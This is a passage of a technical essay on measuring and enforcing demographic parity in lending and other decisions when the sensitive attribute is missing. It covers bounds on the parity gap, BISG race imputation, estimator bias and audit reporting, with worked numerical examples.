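If the bank does know each applicant's group, P(S=1|x) becomes 1 or 0, and D takes just two values, 1/P(S=1) for group 1 and −1/P(S=0) for group 0. The rule then reduces to one threshold per group, which the bank applies to the probability of repayment given both features and group:

- group 1: accept above 1/2 + λ/(2P(S=1))
- group 0: accept above 1/2 − λ/(2P(S=0)).

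The smaller group's threshold moves further. If group 1 is 90% of applicants and λ = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.53 for group 1 and 0.25 for the smaller group. One extra acceptance in the smaller group raises its acceptance rate nine times as much as one refusal lowers the larger group's rate, so it is worth accepting riskier applicants in the smaller group.

Separate thresholds, unlike the group-blind rule, never refuse a person while accepting a less promising member of the same group. The best pair of thresholds is also at least as accurate as the best group-blind rule, because a bank that knows S can ignore it. The objection to separate thresholds is that two applicants with identical features can get different decisions because of their race or sex. The group-blind rule avoids this, but it uses a guess about S based on the features. It is not obvious that applicants should prefer being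 judged on this guess, especially if their features are unusual for their group.

### An attribute predictor and unlabelled data

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) turn the group-blind approach into a practical algorithm in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*. They designed it for predicting numbers, such as a student's grades, and note that it extends to classification. The algorithm needs a model of the outcome, a predictor of P(S|x), each group's share of the population, and feature records that contain neither Y nor S.

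The algorithm first restricts predictions to a grid of possible values. Parity then means that each group must receive each value equally often, within a small tolerance. For a person with features x, the algorithm gives every value on the grid a rating, which is

(price of that value for each group) × (1 − P(S=s|x)/P(S=s)), summed over groups, − (squared prediction error).

The ratio of P(S=s|x) to P(S=s) also appears in D(x). The algorithm converts the ratings into probabilities and draws the prediction at random, with better-rated values more likely. It learns the prices by stochastic gradient descent, using one unlabelled record at a time.

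Gradient descent works here because the probabilities change smoothly with the prices. There is also no surrogate gap, because the random draw determines the actual prediction. A penalty on sampled labels has this gap because it assumes a random draw, but the bank later applies a threshold instead. The drawback of drawing predictions at random is that two people with identical features can receive different ones.

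Chzhen and colleagues prove that, with accurate models, the excess unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of unlabelled records, so quadrupling T halves it. Errors in the attribute predictor add a term that more unlabelled data can't reduce, equal to the typical error in P(S=s|x)/P(S=s). If a group is 10% of the population and the predictor is typically off by 0.02, this error is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The guarantee then allows departures from parity of up to about 20 percentage points, though the actual departures may be much smaller.

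They tested the algorithm on law students' grades and on crime rates in American communities, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute S. In each case they used 40% of the records to train the two models, 40% as unlabelled data and 20% for testing. The unlabelled records did not have to include ethnicity, but the training records included it for every student and community.

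## What can be known about parity when the attribute is not recorded

The group-blind rule and Chzhen and colleagues' algorithm both need some records that link people's features to S, and many institutions have none. American lenders must collect applicants' race for mortgages, but the law generally bars them from asking for it on other kinds of credit (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). A car lender therefore knows whom it accepts, but not how often it accepts each racial group. It lacks the joint distribution of Ŷ and S, which both the parity gap and I(Ŷ;S) depend on.

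Suppose a lender accepts half of its applicants, who are split evenly between groups a and b. If it accepts both groups at the same rate, the gap in acceptance rates and the mutual information are both zero. If it accepts all of a and none of b, the gap is 100 percentage points and the mutual information is 1 bit. Records without S look the same in both cases. More of these records would give a more precise estimate of the overall acceptance rate, but they would still fit both cases.

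Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the data determines its value. Without S, the parity gap is unidentified. Unlike sampling error, this problem doesn't shrink as more of the same data is collected.

### Combining two datasets

An auditor can often add a second dataset. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) analyses the usual arrangement. The lender's dataset links each decision to a proxy Z, such as surname and postcode. The second dataset, such as a census, links Z to S but contains no decisions. The auditor can't merge the two person by person because they share no identifier.

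Call everyone with the same value of Z a cell. The lender's data give the acceptance rate in each cell, and the census gives the share of each group. Group and decision together form a two-by-two table with four unknown entries, and the known totals supply only three independent equations. One number remains free in each cell, the share of people who belong to a and also get accepted. The Fréchet bounds limit it:

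max(0, P(S=a|z) + P(Ŷ=1|z) − 1) ≤ P(S=a, Ŷ=1|z) ≤ min(P(S=a|z), P(Ŷ=1|z)).

The upper bound holds because the accepted members of a can't outnumber either the members of a or the accepted applicants. The lower bound holds because the two groups must overlap if their shares of the cell add up to more than 100%. If 90% of a cell belongs to a and the lender accepts 60% of the cell, at least 50% of the cell must be accepted members of a.

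Let x be the average of this share over all cells, weighted by their size, so that x = P(S=a, Ŷ=1). Then

gap = x / P(S=a) − (P(Ŷ=1) − x) / P(S=b).

The gap rises with x, so setting x to the average lower bound gives the smallest possible gap, and setting it to the average upper bound gives the largest. Kallus and colleagues prove that this range is sharp, meaning that it contains exactly the gaps that are consistent with both datasets. No statistical method can narrow it without further assumptions or data.

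### A worked example

In this example, a lender's 200 applicants fall into two cells of 100. In cell 1, 90 applicants belong to group a and the lender accepts 60 of the 100. In cell 2, 10 belong to group a and the lender accepts 40 of the 100. Overall, each group has 100 members and the lender accepts half of all applicants. The table gives three of the many ways the acceptances in each cell could be split between the groups.

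| | Cell 1: accepted from a / from b | Cell 2: accepted from a / from b | Acceptance rates, a and b | Gap | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 50 of 90 / 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 / 40 of 90 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions unrelated to group within cells | 54 of 90 / 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 / 36 of 90 | 58% and 42% | 0.16 | 0.019 bits |
| Largest gap | 60 of 90 / 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 / 30 of 90 | 70% and 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 bits |

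The gap can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the mutual information anything from 0 to about 0.12 bits. The lender may satisfy parity exactly, or it may accept one group at less than half the rate of the other. Without the proxy, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1. The extremes require odd behaviour, such as accepting every member of b in one cell and no member of a in the other. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the gap lies somewhere between them, but that guess rests on a belief about lenders rather than on the data.

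Subtracting the smallest gap from the largest gives a simple formula for the width of the range:

width = E[ min( P(S=a|Z), P(S=b|Z), P(Ŷ=1|Z), P(Ŷ=0|Z) ) ] / ( P(S=a) P(S=b) ).

Each cell contributes the smallest of the four shares. Here that is 0.1 in both cells, and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. A cell contributes nothing if all its members belong to one group or all receive the same decision. Kallus and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the data identify the gap only if every cell meets one of these two conditions.

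No realistic proxy predicts race perfectly, but the parity gap can still be identified if the proxy Z determines the decision. A deterministic classifier gives the same decision to everyone with the same features, so Z meets this condition if it includes all of the classifier's inputs, even if those inputs predict race poorly. The usual obstacle for an auditor is that the census, which would be used to relate Z to race, doesn't contain the bank's features.

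The analysis also assumes that the census shares hold for applicants. If members of one group apply less often than their neighbours, the shares are wrong and the range may not contain the true gap.

### Assumptions that produce a single figure

Auditors usually report a single number instead of a range, and getting one requires an assumption. The most common assumption is that decisions are unrelated to group within each cell, as in the middle row of the table, which gives a gap of 0.16. Another method assigns everyone to the more likely group. All of cell 1 then counts as a and all of cell 2 as b, so the estimated gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

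*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) argues that the first assumption is likely to fail when Z consists of surname, address and a few other characteristics, because race plays a significant role in so many aspects of society. The paper's own method assumes, in Xin and colleagues' summary, that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. If the two cells in the example were two surnames in one neighbourhood, group a would have the same acceptance rate A in both, and b the same rate B:

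0.9A + 0.1B = 0.6 and 0.1A + 0.9B = 0.4.

The solution is A = 0.625 and B = 0.375, a gap of 0.25. So the same data yield a gap of 0.16, 0.2 or 0.25, depending on the method, and we can't tell from the data which is right. The surname assumption seems the most defensible of the three for a computer that never reads the name, but it is much less defensible for a loan officer who does.

### Thresholded and weighted estimates

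The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address, in a case over car loans that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. Critics cited studies in which BISG exaggerated racial disparities in mortgage lending, where lenders do record race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explained why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

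They compared a thresholded estimator with a weighted one. The thresholded estimator assigns a person to a group if the predicted probability of membership exceeds a cut-off q of at least 0.5, and drops everyone it can't assign. The weighted estimator keeps everyone, counting someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a as 0.7 of a member of a and 0.3 of a member of b. In the worked example it gives 0.16, the same answer as assuming that decisions are unrelated to group within cells.

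With two groups and accurate probabilities, the weighted estimator has a single source of error:

weighted gap − true gap = − E[ Cov(1[S=a], Ŷ | Z) ] / ( P(S=a) P(S=b) ).

The covariance is positive when members of a are accepted more often than other people in the same cell. Weighting then understates the gap in favour of a, because it assigns both groups the cell's average acceptance rate. If members of b are accepted more often than others in their cell, weighting overstates the gap. In the worked example, weighting gives a gap of 0.16, which is 0.24 too low if the true gap is 0.4 and 0.16 too high if the true gap is 0.

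Thresholding has the same problem and adds another. If 70 of 100 residents in a high-income neighbourhood belong to a, and 30 of 100 in a low-income neighbourhood do, thresholding labels everyone in the first as a and everyone in the second as b. The first two policies in the table come from Chen and colleagues, and the third shows the error in the opposite direction.

| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
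|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the high-income area and nobody in the other | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 70% of a and 80% of b in the high-income area, 20% and 30% in the other | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves 80% of a and 30% of b in the high-income area, 70% and 20% in the other | 54 points | 30 points | 12 points |

Under the first policy, thresholding assigns the 30 successful members of b to a and the 30 unsuccessful members of a to b. Both mistakes widen the estimated gap. The weighted estimate is exact because neighbours get the same treatment whatever their group. Under the second policy, b does better than a in each area, so both estimators overstate the gap. Under the third, a does much better than b in each area, so both understate it.

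Chen and colleagues prove that thresholding overstates the gap if two conditions hold and at least one of the differences they describe is not zero. First, in areas that either group dominates, members of b do at least as well as members of a. Second, members of a do at least as well in areas that a dominates as elsewhere, while members of b do no better in areas that b dominates than elsewhere. If all these comparisons reverse, thresholding understates the gap. If only some reverse, the net error depends on the sizes of the differences, and a high cut-off usually gives more weight to differences between areas.

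They tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial composition of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Thresholding overstated the white-Black and white-Hispanic gaps in approval rates. Weighting understated them, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The overstatement from thresholding depended heavily on the cut-off. It grew when the cut-off was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, which also increased the share of applicants without an assigned race from 6.5% to 63%.

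The smaller error at 0.5 doesn't make it a good cut-off, because it arose when differences within tracts happened to offset more of the differences between them, which may not happen in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas, thresholding overstated or understated the gap depending on the cut-off, while weighting understated it only slightly.

The two estimates do not bound the true gap, even though they fell on either side of it for Black and Hispanic applicants. In the worked example, the estimates are 0.16 and 0.2, but the true gap can be 0 or 0.4.

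Many audits estimate disparities by regression to adjust for risk or income, and using predicted race can also bias these estimates. Xin and colleagues show that the coefficient for each predicted group is a mixture of the true group effects. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 more than white drivers, 70% of the people an auditor classifies as Black are Black, and 5% of those classified as white are Black. If the classification errors are otherwise unrelated to price, the regression reports a difference of $70 − $5 = $65. But the errors usually are related to price. Xin and colleagues linked self-reported race from North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The errors varied with each area's racial composition and wealth, and remained correlated with the part of the premium that the control variables didn't explain. Estimates based on predicted race could therefore be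 too small or too large.

### How wide the range is in practice

Kallus and colleagues computed their bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications from white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They hid the applicants' race, used county, income or both as the proxy, and took the full set of such applications as the second dataset. Every range was wide and contained both the true gap and zero. County predicted race better than income did, and combining the two added very little. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would not have narrowed the ranges much.

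They then also assumed that the relationship between race and approval is similar among people with similar incomes. This narrowed the range for the income proxy enough to show that lenders approved white applicants more often than Black applicants, or about equally often. It didn't show how large the difference was, and it remained unclear whether lenders approved white or Asian applicants more often.

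The range was more informative in a medical example with 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. An algorithm recommended a high or low dose, and the example measured the gap in how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. This gap is part of separation, not parity. The proxies were two genes that affect the right dose and vary with ancestry. With them, the range showed that the algorithm recommended a high dose less often to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one. Adding current medications showed that the gap between white and Asian patients was substantial, but the direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unknown.

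When there are several groups, a proxy can be much more useful for some comparisons between them than for others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) treated race as unrecorded for 30,162 people in the Adult data and predicted it from occupation, family relationship, native region and other features. The predictions contained about 31 times as much usable variation for the best-measured combination of racial income differences as for the worst-measured one. The paper cautions that the assumptions behind such estimates are not guaranteed to hold, since the features used to predict race may themselves affect income.

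### Narrower ranges from weaker assumptions

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) gives auditors an option between a wide range and a single questionable figure. It narrows the range by using the relationship between decisions and true group among people with the same predicted probability, and the relationship between decisions and predicted probability among people of the same true group.

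If the first relationship is positive, the weighted estimate is too low, by the covariance formula. If the second is positive, the slope of a regression of decisions on the predicted probability is too high. In the worked example that slope is (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. An auditor who knew only that both relationships were positive could therefore conclude that the gap lies between 0.16 and 0.25, which rules out parity. Checking the two signs requires knowing the group of some people, but far fewer than a complete dataset would contain.

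Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, applied a bounding strategy of this kind to about 148 million American tax returns. The tax authority doesn't record race or use it to choose whom to audit, so the researchers predicted race from names and neighbourhoods. They checked their assumptions on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race was in other government records. The audit rate was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others. The overall rate was 0.54%, so Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

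The Fréchet bounds couldn't establish even the direction of this disparity, partly because the audit rate is so low. In a cell where the authority audits 0.54% of taxpayers, the bounds are consistent with all of the audited people being Black, or none of them, as long as Black taxpayers make up between 0.54% and 99.46% of the cell. With almost any realistic proxy, most cells fall within those limits. For rare decisions such as tax audits or fraud investigations, the assumption-free range will seldom be informative, and a modest sample with recorded race is very useful.

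### Estimates from separate incomplete datasets

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank whose classifier uses savings and occupation, and a census that links occupation to ethnicity. The bank knows what its classifier predicts for each combination of savings and occupation, but not how savings vary with ethnicity among people in the same occupation.

Ramineni and colleagues reduced each variable to two values, which leaves eight unknown probabilities and six independent equations. Two numbers are free, so a computer can try every combination of 100 values for each and keep those that give a valid distribution. They did this for 25,000 simulated cases, in most of which the two datasets differed somewhat on the shared variable. The range of possible gaps always contained the true one, but its average width was 57 points.

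They also proposed using the average of the possible gaps as an estimate, but it could easily be far off for any one bank because its errors had a standard deviation of about 15 points. They were too generous in calling it reasonably accurate on the basis of a mean error of only −0.2 points. The mean error was bound to be small because they drew the simulated populations at random without favouring either group, whereas real discrimination favours one.

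The tests on real data support the ranges better than the single estimates. On a simplified version of the Adult data, with sex as S, every possible ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, so the auditor could conclude that the classifier fails the four-fifths rule without knowing anyone's sex. Two methods that assume a particular form of independence gave ratios that were off by 0.05 and 0.16 on the full Adult data, but both were almost exactly right on COMPAS, with race as S. An auditor without S cannot tell which situation applies. Trying every possibility also soon becomes impractical, because the number of unknown probabilities doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable.

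### What an audit should report

A range of possible gaps that includes zero doesn't show that a classifier is fair. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that a verdict of compliance should require positive evidence that the disparity is small, not just a failure to detect one. An auditor can apply this standard to a range by setting a tolerance in advance, say 5 points. The classifier passes if the whole range lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole range lies outside it. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive, as it would be in the worked example.

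The pricing paper tested 34 Illinois insurers, and all of them failed on conditional demographic parity. Customers in minority ZIP codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than those in white ZIP codes of comparable risk. Comparing ZIP codes avoids guessing anyone's race, but it doesn't reveal the gap between individuals of different races, for the same reason that cell totals don't. In a second test, for proxy discrimination, all 34 insurers had statistically significant results when the standard error was calculated with the correct formula. The effect was also large enough to flag 16 of them, while standard practice would have flagged none.

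An institution often has S for only some people, and the gap it measures can depend on who is missing. Suppose a bank accepts half of each group, and everyone states their race except half of the refused applicants in group b. Among the people who answered, b's acceptance rate is 50/(50 + 25), or 67%, so the measured gap between the groups is 17 points when the true gap is zero.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes that audits disclose how many labels are missing and whether some groups lose more than others, along with seven other items. Several of these items apply to audits that compare methods for reducing unfairness and recommend one. In experiments on American census data, hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different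 random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. An audit that reported only the first figure would therefore attribute ordinary instability to missing data. Tomar concedes that the comparison isn't quite even, because a new seed also changed which records the audit used.

When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases. Much of this came from two methods that have no effect without group labels and so produce exactly the same model as ordinary training. Counting identical models once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

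Tomar hid the labels for S from the methods but used the true labels to measure each method's gap and choose between them. An auditor without those labels could do neither, so these results don't mean that audits can be done without S.

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish ratios of selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. Tomar would add a baseline from rerunning the audit and a list showing which candidate models are identical and which group is worst off. When an audit relies on predicted race, the most useful addition would be the full range of gaps that fit the data, alongside the single estimate and the assumption that produced it.

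## Inferring the attribute from proxies

A lender that isn't allowed to ask applicants their race can guess it from their names and addresses, then train its classifier to accept the guessed groups at equal rates. Regulators and large companies already use such guesses to measure disparities. Meta and Twitter, for example, have predicted race from location (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, 2022). Researchers are also using them more, and the best-known method received more than three times as many citations in 2024 as in 2020 (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, *Imputing Race*, 2026).

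The main argument for guessing S is that disparities often can't be measured otherwise. A lender with no estimate of S can't detect a gap of 30 points, let alone reduce it. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023) add in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* that banning such guesses could amount to "fairness through unawareness", the discredited policy of just deleting S.

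The guesses don't have to be right about each person. Auto Finance News quotes Marc Elliott, who led the development of the best-known method, as saying that the method can compare large groups much more accurately than it can tell whether a particular person is Black. A lender that learns the true group of even 1% of its applicants can check how much error the guesses introduce.

### How BISG works

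The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) in the Ally Bank case. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure.

1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90% of Americans. The list gives the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic categories. For example, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white.
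2. Locate the applicant's address in a census block group, or in a ZIP code if the address is imprecise. For each category, calculate what share of the country's adults in that category live there.
3. Combine the two with Bayes' theorem:

P(race | name, place) = P(race | name) × P(place | race) / (sum of the same product over all races).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the other 27% of Smiths are Black, and that a block group is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white adults and 10 in 100,000 of its Black adults. Multiplying each group's share of Smiths by its rate in the block group gives 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for white adults and 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 for Black adults. A Smith who lives there therefore has a probability of 2.7/3.43, or 79%, of being Black, compared with 27% based on the name alone.

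The multiplication is valid only if name and place are independent among people of the same race, which is doubtful for broad racial categories. Someone named Nguyen is more likely to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood than in an Indian one, but BISG treats the two neighbourhoods alike if they contain equal shares of the country's Asian adults. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Greengard and Gelman analysed the resulting bias and proposed using voter files that record surname and location together. A variant called BIFSG adds first names, which requires a further independence assumption.

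The CFPB leaves out applicants whose surnames aren't on the list and expects this to remove about a tenth of the records. Elliott's original version keeps them and uses the racial make-up of everyone with an unlisted surname.

### When parity between guessed groups means real parity

Let A and B be the acceptance rates of the true groups a and b. Suppose the proxy's errors are unrelated to decisions within each true group, so members of a have the acceptance rate A whether or not the lender guesses their group correctly, and members of b have the rate B. Let e_a be the share of people in guessed group a who really belong to b, and e_b the share of people in guessed group b who really belong to a. The guessed groups' acceptance rates are then mixtures of A and B:

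- guessed group a: (1 − e_a)A + e_a B
- guessed group b: e_b A + (1 − e_b)B.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

proxy gap = (1 − e_a − e_b) × (A − B).

For an imperfect proxy that is better than chance, the factor lies between 0 and 1. The proxy gap is therefore smaller than the true gap unless both are zero, so a developer who closes the proxy gap also closes the true one. If 90% of one guessed group and 10% of the other belong to group a, the factor is 0.8, and a remaining proxy gap of 4 points means a true gap of 5. If each guessed group is only 69% correct, the factor is 0.38, and the same proxy gap means a true gap of about 11.

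Under this condition, a proxy that makes more mistakes about one group than the other does no harm. Bharti and colleagues describe a result by Awasthi and colleagues that, for equalized odds and a given number of errors, the estimate is best when the errors are split most unequally between the groups. Parity behaves similarly. With two equal groups and 10% of people misclassified, the factor is 0.80 if the errors fall equally on both groups, and 0.83 if the lender's only errors are mistaking members of b for members of a.

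The condition often fails because the classifier and the proxy use related information. Members of b who live among members of a are more likely to end up in guessed group a. They may also have schools and incomes similar to their neighbours', which would give them a better chance of acceptance than other members of b.

When the condition fails, exact parity on the proxy can hide a real gap. Suppose there are two cells of 100 applicants. Cell 1 is 90% group a and cell 2 is 10% group a, and the lender accepts 50 people from each. The proxy gap is zero, whether the lender assigns everyone to the more likely group or weights them by probability. Three of the possibilities are:

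| | Cell 1: accepted from a / from b | Cell 2: accepted from a / from b | Acceptance rates, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in favour of a | 50 of 90 / 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 / 40 of 90 | 60% and 40% |
| No gap | 45 of 90 / 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 / 45 of 90 | 50% and 50% |
| Largest gap in favour of b | 40 of 90 / 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 / 50 of 90 | 40% and 60% |

Training can make this worse. A classifier that must equalise its predictions across the two cells can still gain accuracy from any feature that predicts the label, including features that separate a from b within a cell. The condition may therefore hold before training but fail afterwards.

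Zhu and colleagues guessed race from surnames in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, and found a gap of about 2 points between the guessed groups, while the true gap was over 10. The proxy also made random forests look fairer than decision trees (both are standard types of classifier), when they were actually less fair. If the proxy's errors had been unrelated to both models' decisions, they would have shrunk both gaps by the same factor and preserved their order. Unless the reversal was due to chance, the errors were related to the decisions of at least one model.

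Weighting by accurate probabilities gives the true gap exactly if the classifier is group-blind and the proxy uses all of the classifier's features. BISG doesn't meet the second condition when a lender's classifier also uses income and past debts, as it may, because BISG uses only names and addresses.

### The second argmax

Many users of these methods replace the probabilities with the single most probable group. This second argmax discards information, just as the classifier's own argmax does. If everyone in a neighbourhood has a 30% probability of being Black and a higher probability of belonging to another group, this rule labels nobody there as Black.

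Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, measured the effect of assigning each person to their most probable group in a commercial file of American voters. In North Carolina, where most voters state their race when they register, these labels gave a Black share of the electorate 28.2% below the true one. Of that shortfall, 16.3 percentage points arose because the probabilities were too low, and the other 11.9 came from converting them to labels. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels gave a lower count of voters of colour than the sum of the probabilities did.

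The table compares several ways of assigning labels to 6.4 million North Carolina voters. Its last column adds up the differences between each group's share of the labels and its true share.

| Rule | Correct labels | Total error in group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable group | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Most probable group, if at least 80% likely | 92.8% of those labelled | 35.2 points |
| Random draw from the probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
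| Joint matching | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

The 80% rule left 32% of voters without a label. Joint matching labels everyone at once, so that the group totals match the sums of the probabilities. If two people each have a 50% chance of belonging to either group, it can put one in each. It is almost as accurate as the argmax and halves the error in the group shares. The remaining error comes from the probabilities. But correct totals don't guarantee a correct parity gap, because the lender may accept mislabeled people at a different rate from the rest of their group.

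The mislabelling also varies by place. BISG gives a Black voter in a mostly white area a lower probability of being Black than someone with the same name in a mostly Black area, and the argmax then labels many of these voters white. A parity penalty based on these labels would mainly compare Black neighbourhoods with everywhere else. It could miss discrimination against Black people in white areas, where Dong and colleagues think they may face the most.

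This second argmax also blocks gradients. If one network predicts both the group and the decision, a small change in its weights usually leaves the guessed group the same, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the group prediction is zero. This can be useful because, as Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, training shouldn't be able to lower the penalty by changing who counts as a member of which group. A network that gave everyone a 50% probability of belonging to each group would have a weighted gap of zero, whatever its decisions. Jiang and colleagues keep the probabilities but treat them as constants when they differentiate the penalty. Versions without this safeguard did worse in most of their experiments. The main reason to avoid the second argmax is therefore that it discards uncertainty, counting a guess that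 is 51% likely to be right as much as a certain one.

### Training with a small labelled sample

Elzayn and colleagues, whose narrower ranges for the true gap came up earlier, also train classifiers. They use BISG probabilities for everyone and the true race of a few people. Let π be a person's estimated probability of belonging to group a. The weighted gap, as before, is too low if E[Cov(Ŷ, S | π)] is positive. The slope of a regression of decisions on π has a different error:

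slope = true gap + E[Cov(Ŷ, π | S)] / Var(π).

When the proxy's errors are unrelated to decisions within each true group, this covariance is zero and the slope equals the true gap. To avoid relying on that condition, Elzayn and colleagues minimise the prediction loss while requiring that the slope not exceed a limit α and that neither average covariance be negative. The true gap then lies between the weighted gap and the slope, so it can't exceed α. They calculate the slope using everyone's data and the covariances using only data from people whose race they know. They also solve the problem with all the signs reversed, in case the gap runs the other way, and keep the solution with the lower loss.

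They tested this on predictions of who voted in the 2016 American general election, comparing Black and non-Black voters. For models they had already trained, they used 150,000 voters in each of six states and took the race of 1,500 as known. Their ranges always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. The ranges also nearly always showed which group had the higher rate.

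The training experiments used voters in Florida and set four limits (4, 6, 8 and 10 points) on each of three gaps, the parity gap and two gaps in error rates. Averaged over ten trials, the method's gaps on new data met all 12 targets. Training on the 1,500 labelled voters alone met none, and two rival methods met one between them. The method sometimes lost less accuracy than its rivals, by up to 5 percentage points, but it lost more when it limited the gap in false positives, where it also reduced the disparity by much more.

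The covariance checks are of little use unless the labelled sample resembles everyone else. A voluntary survey may not produce such a sample, and if a tenth of 1,500 respondents belong to the smaller group, the checks depend heavily on 150 people. Still, this is the most convincing of the training methods that use proxies, because it tests whether errors are related to decisions instead of assuming they aren't.

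### When some people decline to answer

Jiang and colleagues study data in which some people decline to state their group, at rates that differ between groups. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that models the data through a few hidden variables, and treat the true group as one of them. The network estimates each group's refusal rate and each person's probable group while it learns to predict the label. They average the fairness penalty over 100 random draws of the missing groups.

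The model assumes that refusal depends only on a person's group. This is wrong if a bank's rejected applicants are less willing to answer, because the members of a group who answered would not represent those who refused.

In the hardest experiments, Jiang and colleagues hid the attribute for 40% of one group and 80% of the other, along with a quarter of the target labels. On the Adult census data, with sex as the attribute, the network estimated the hidden shares at 43% and 86%. It was less accurate in an easier version, estimating 32% and 35% when the true shares were 20% and 40%. For a given error rate, its hard decisions were generally fairer than those of other methods that also lacked the hidden values, both on Adult and on celebrity photographs. But these tests measured gaps among people with the same label, so they support the method for equalized odds more directly than for parity.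 The basic version of the penalty also compares average scores, so decisions made by taking the argmax can still differ between groups even when the group probabilities are correct.

### Inferring a hidden attribute without any labels

*Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu and Wang, 2022) introduces FairWS, a method that aims to train a fair classifier without a record of anyone's group. The developer names some features that should be related to S. For sex in the Adult data, these are age, relationship and marital status. A variational autoencoder models the data with two sets of hidden variables, one meant to represent S and the other everything else. The first set can affect the named features and the label, but not the remaining features. An additional term discourages mutual information between the two sets, and a penalty reduces the covariance between the classifier's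 scores and the variables meant to represent S.

The table lists accuracy, then the parity gap, which is a difference in average scores, in percentage points. S is sex in the first dataset, age in the second, and how generously users rate their favourite titles in the third.

| Training | Adult | Credit records | Reviews of animated titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.6%, 8.9 | 73.1%, 10.1 | 75.5%, 39.1 |
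| Penalty with the true S | 84.5%, 5.8 | 71.3%, 8.7 | 73.8%, 26.4 |
| FairWS | 83.3%, 4.6 | 71.9%, 7.4 | 73.2%, 26.3 |

FairWS seems to match a penalty that uses the true attribute S, but Zhu and Wang could have made that penalty stronger, and none of the gaps is close to zero. The gap without a penalty is 8.9 points, about half of what Kamishima and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured on versions of the same data, so Zhu and Wang's figures are best compared only with each other.

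The inferred variables were only moderately good at identifying S. When Zhu and Wang used them to sort people into two clusters, the AUROC was 0.77 on Adult, 0.71 on the credit records and 0.79 on the reviews, where 0.5 is chance. Randomly chosen features gave 0.67 on Adult. The AUROC also depended on a setting that controls how much information the hidden variables hold. At high values it fell to 0.5, and a developer with no record of S couldn't have noticed the drop.

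The method does not ensure that the hidden variables represent the intended attribute. Marital status is related to age as well as sex, so the variables could just as well represent age groups. The Adult dataset is an easy test because its relationship categories include "husband" and "wife", which reveal sex. Without some labels to check against, a low penalty in FairWS is poor evidence that the classifier treats the intended groups equally.

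### Controlling the worst case

Bharti and colleagues take the more cautious approach of minimizing the largest gap consistent with the data, rather than estimating the true gap. They use equalized odds, so they compare true positive rates and false positive rates between groups instead of overall acceptance rates. The method needs one dataset with features and S, another with features and labels, and a group predictor with known error rates. The predictor must be accurate relative to the classifier's own rates. In a test on Californian health insurance data, this requirement failed for false positives because they were rare.

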